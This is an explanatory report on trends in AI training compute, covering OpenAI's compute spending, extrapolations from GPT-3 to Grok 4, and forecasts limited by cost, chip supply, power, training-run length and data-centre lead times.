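Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing, using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users) and about $5 billion on research and development. The second figure combines $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research. The reports gave only $1 billion for research, spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. The documents dated from September, so they relied on projections for the rest of the year.

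Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $390 million. The final training runs for all the models cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release.

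Two smaller Chinese companies had similar shares. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents from the companies' stock market listings and found that final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They caution that these are shares of money, not of FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

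Each of these figures covers a single period, so they cannot show whether the share is falling. OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, provides better evidence. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

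Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI based GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because applying the new methods to a model that large would have required more experiments and data than it had time for. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI does not publish its training compute figures, so outsiders can't easily check them.

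Deciding which compute to count as part of a training run is also becoming harder. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's training compute should include the compute that went into the large one.

A company's total computing capacity avoids these problems, though it also includes inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4x a year. Inference used about half of that capacity in 2025, a larger share than in 2024, so the capacity left for research and training grew more slowly, perhaps threefold in 2025. More recent figures cover only spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and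 3x for OpenAI. Outsiders do not know how much of that money went to larger training runs rather than to experiments or serving customers.

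## Forecasting with the trend, and the case that it cannot last

The simplest way to forecast training compute is to start from a known model and multiply by the growth factor once for every year that passes:

future compute = starting compute × (growth per year)^(years elapsed)

Epoch AI checked the trend against past models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The same growth gives 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10²⁵.

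Predicting GPT-4's compute from GPT-3's is an easy test of the 4x to 5x annual growth rate, because Epoch AI derived that rate from data that included both models. Using only models from before GPT-3, a forecaster would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 is inside that range, but after less than three years the top of the range is already nine times the bottom.

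xAI's Grok 4 is a fairer test, since it came out in July 2025, after Epoch AI had published its rate. Extending the calculation to that month gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4x a year and 1.2 × 10²⁷ at 5x. The estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶, lies between them and implies growth of 4.2x a year since GPT-3. For December 2026 the same two lines give roughly 3 × 10²⁷ and 1 × 10²⁸, but there are too few recent estimates to check them.

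A projection depends as much on its starting point as on its growth rate. The table projects the training compute of a model released in March 2023 from two earlier record-holders, using three published doubling times. These projections only apply the formula above, and nobody published them as forecasts.

| Starting point | Doubling every 9.9 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 3.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
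| AlphaGo Zero (2 × 10²³ FLOP, October 2017) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero's training compute with a doubling time of 9.9 months gives almost exactly GPT-4's compute, while 5.7 months gives more than 25 times as much and 3.4 months several thousand times as much. Extrapolating from GPT-3, 5.7 months fits and 9.9 months gives about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend of its time that only a slow growth rate leads from it to GPT-4. Starting from a fitted line instead of a single model avoids this problem, but the forecaster still has to choose which systems to fit.

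### Forecasts that use the trend

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will pass such thresholds. It starts with the largest training run of each year, which it assumes will grow by 4.6x a year. It then distributes the other models below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. Its central estimate is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

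When Epoch AI tested the method on data up to 2022, its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by 5 on average across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. The figure for 2027 may be too high, because Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The figure for 2030 depends less on the growth rate than one might expect. By then 10²⁶ FLOP would be an ordinary amount of training compute, so the total number of models matters more than the size of the largest. Even if spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, 61 models pass the threshold. The central scenario also seems to include a slowdown already, since the cost of the largest cluster rises 2.3x a year, from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030, whereas Epoch AI puts the historical trend at about 3x.

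*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Sevilla and colleagues for past growth and uses a doubling time of about seven months for the largest models. It projects training runs with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. At seven months per doubling, a thousandfold increase would take just under six years and arrive in early 2029, so the later dates allow for some slowing as costs rise. CNAS then multiplies by roughly another thousand to account for better training methods, which gives "effective compute" a million times GPT-4's.

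### From compute to capability

The rate of progress in training methods is much less certain than the growth rate of training compute. According to Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, estimates of that progress range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by 19 and the higher one by about 4,200. Whether training compute grows 4x or 5x a year makes only a threefold difference over the same period.

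Forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability also requires an assumption about how much compute that level needs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines such an estimate with projections of investment, computing costs and algorithmic progress. With default settings, it gives a high chance that transformative AI, which would have dramatic effects on areas such as science, will arrive by 2050. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models in the decade to 2024 to scale, which gives some basis for linking compute to capability, but recent evidence shows that the link can be loose.

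Scaling laws relate compute to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. If compute grows at a steady rate, loss should therefore fall more and more slowly.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the models' loss on a fixed set of data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated for the evaluator METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

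Much of the acceleration may simply be one company catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research to several larger runs. gw does not claim to know this, but it fits the timing. Whether or not gw is right, a forecaster who assumed smooth growth in compute would have missed both the delay and the jump.

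Loss also only partly predicts what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

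The same change is visible across the industry. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three of four measures. The known training compute figures show no matching acceleration, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low.

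### Cost, chip supply and engineering

In *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for the research centre CSET, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made an early case that the growth could not last. They projected growth forward at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and asked when the world would run out of money or chips.

They priced compute at Google's advertised rates, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that price, and with chips running at full speed, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. If the 3.4-month trend had continued, the largest model would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By October 2024 it would have cost a larger share of the economy than the Apollo programme did in a year (about $450 billion), and by June 2026 it would have cost more than US GDP. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

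Their estimate for chips was similar. They assumed that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, a figure they considered generous. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed all of those chips for three years. With ten times as many chips, the limit would have arrived only one year later.

The growth rate makes a much bigger difference. If compute doubles every six months from GPT-3's actual level, and prices stay constant, the cost of the largest model passes the Apollo figure in mid-2029 and US GDP in about 2032. Part of this delay comes from the lower starting point, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the 3.4-month trend predicted for its release date. Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the 3.4-month trend would break, and they suspected it already had. But they also expected future progress to rely far less on massive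 increases in compute, whereas compute kept growing 4x to 5x a year for at least several more years.

Their third argument was about engineering. Chips that share a large model have to keep passing results to one another, and Lohn and Musser called this traffic arguably the main obstacle to further growth. Developers have since found ways around it, at least in part. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, used 4,480 GPUs in total, with each copy of the model occupying 280, while xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs to train Grok 3.

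Cost remains a serious limit. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5x a year, even though chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The final training run for GPT-4.5 cost roughly $390 million in early 2025 or shortly before. Growth of 3.5x a year would take that to about $200 billion in early 2030.

The main reply is that AI companies' revenue is growing rapidly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Revenue has roughly kept pace with training costs, but it cannot do so for long, because tripling every year for another five years would take OpenAI's revenue alone to almost $10 trillion a year.

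### How long a training run can last

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. In Epoch AI's data on large models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Multiplying these gives 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measures directly, because the data doesn't include all three figures for every model.

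The length of runs has a natural limit. A run that has to finish by a given date must start earlier if it is longer, with older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, the useful result of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to

T × g^(−T)

which is largest when T = 1 / ln(g). Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so *g* is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the range is 6 to 14 months.

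In a different sample, the five largest language models at any time since 2020, the length of training runs has grown 1.4x a year. At that pace, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. After five years, the largest run would have less than a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

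If training runs stop getting longer, developers could compensate by buying chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres. They may already have to, because competition pushes them to release models often. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, which is close to the 100 days often guessed for GPT-4. If those estimates are right, runs have stopped getting longer well short of nine months.

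### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) asked whether growth of 4x a year was technically feasible until the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint by 2030 | Expected supply | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
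| Power, sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency limits training because some steps must happen one after another, so adding chips eventually stops making a run faster. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached.

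Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Without longer runs, it would be about 17 gigawatts.

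Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the US to have about 30 GW of power. It assumed that the leading company would have a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW. The 80% seems generous, because Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* finds that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI's power today. If the company could devote only a third of its share, it would have about 3 GW, half of what the run needs. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore looks feasible only if a company sets aside most of its capacity for it.

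Data centre construction has roughly kept pace with the trend so far. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Running at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is within the range the trend gives for December 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. On the same assumptions, Hyperion could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is close to the 4x line for that date but only a fifth of the value on the 5x line.

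Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will fund such projects in stages and wait to see the returns from each. The waits get longer as projects grow. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

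The size of this effect is uncertain, and xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The predicted slowdown is not yet visible in spending either. When Epoch AI made the argument, it estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2x a year, but in November 2026 it put the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considers growth likely to continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

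### Running out of other people's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small part of its output. At the end of 2025 they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's article of May 2026. In its illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples:

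share after n years = 20% × (4/3)^n

Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's total supply.

Later figures bring that point closer. Epoch AI found in late 2026 that the capacity of newly sold chips was growing 2.5x a year, and if this continues, the total stock will soon grow at about the same rate. At 2.5x instead of 3x, the two companies would need all the world's AI compute after about three and a half years, around mid-2029. Other developers would presumably outbid them for some of it well before then.

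This limits each company's total compute more directly than it limits the size of its largest training run. Final runs have been a small part of research spending, so companies could keep them growing for a while by cutting back on experiments. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that this shift could sustain growth of 5x a year for another one to two years.

Once the leading companies have used up the available share, they could keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry grew at that rate. Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. But it sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, the chips would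 improve, and companies could still train new models with the compute they had.

A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Starting from 5x a year, that would mean growth of 1.5x to 1.7x a year, about the same as before 2010.
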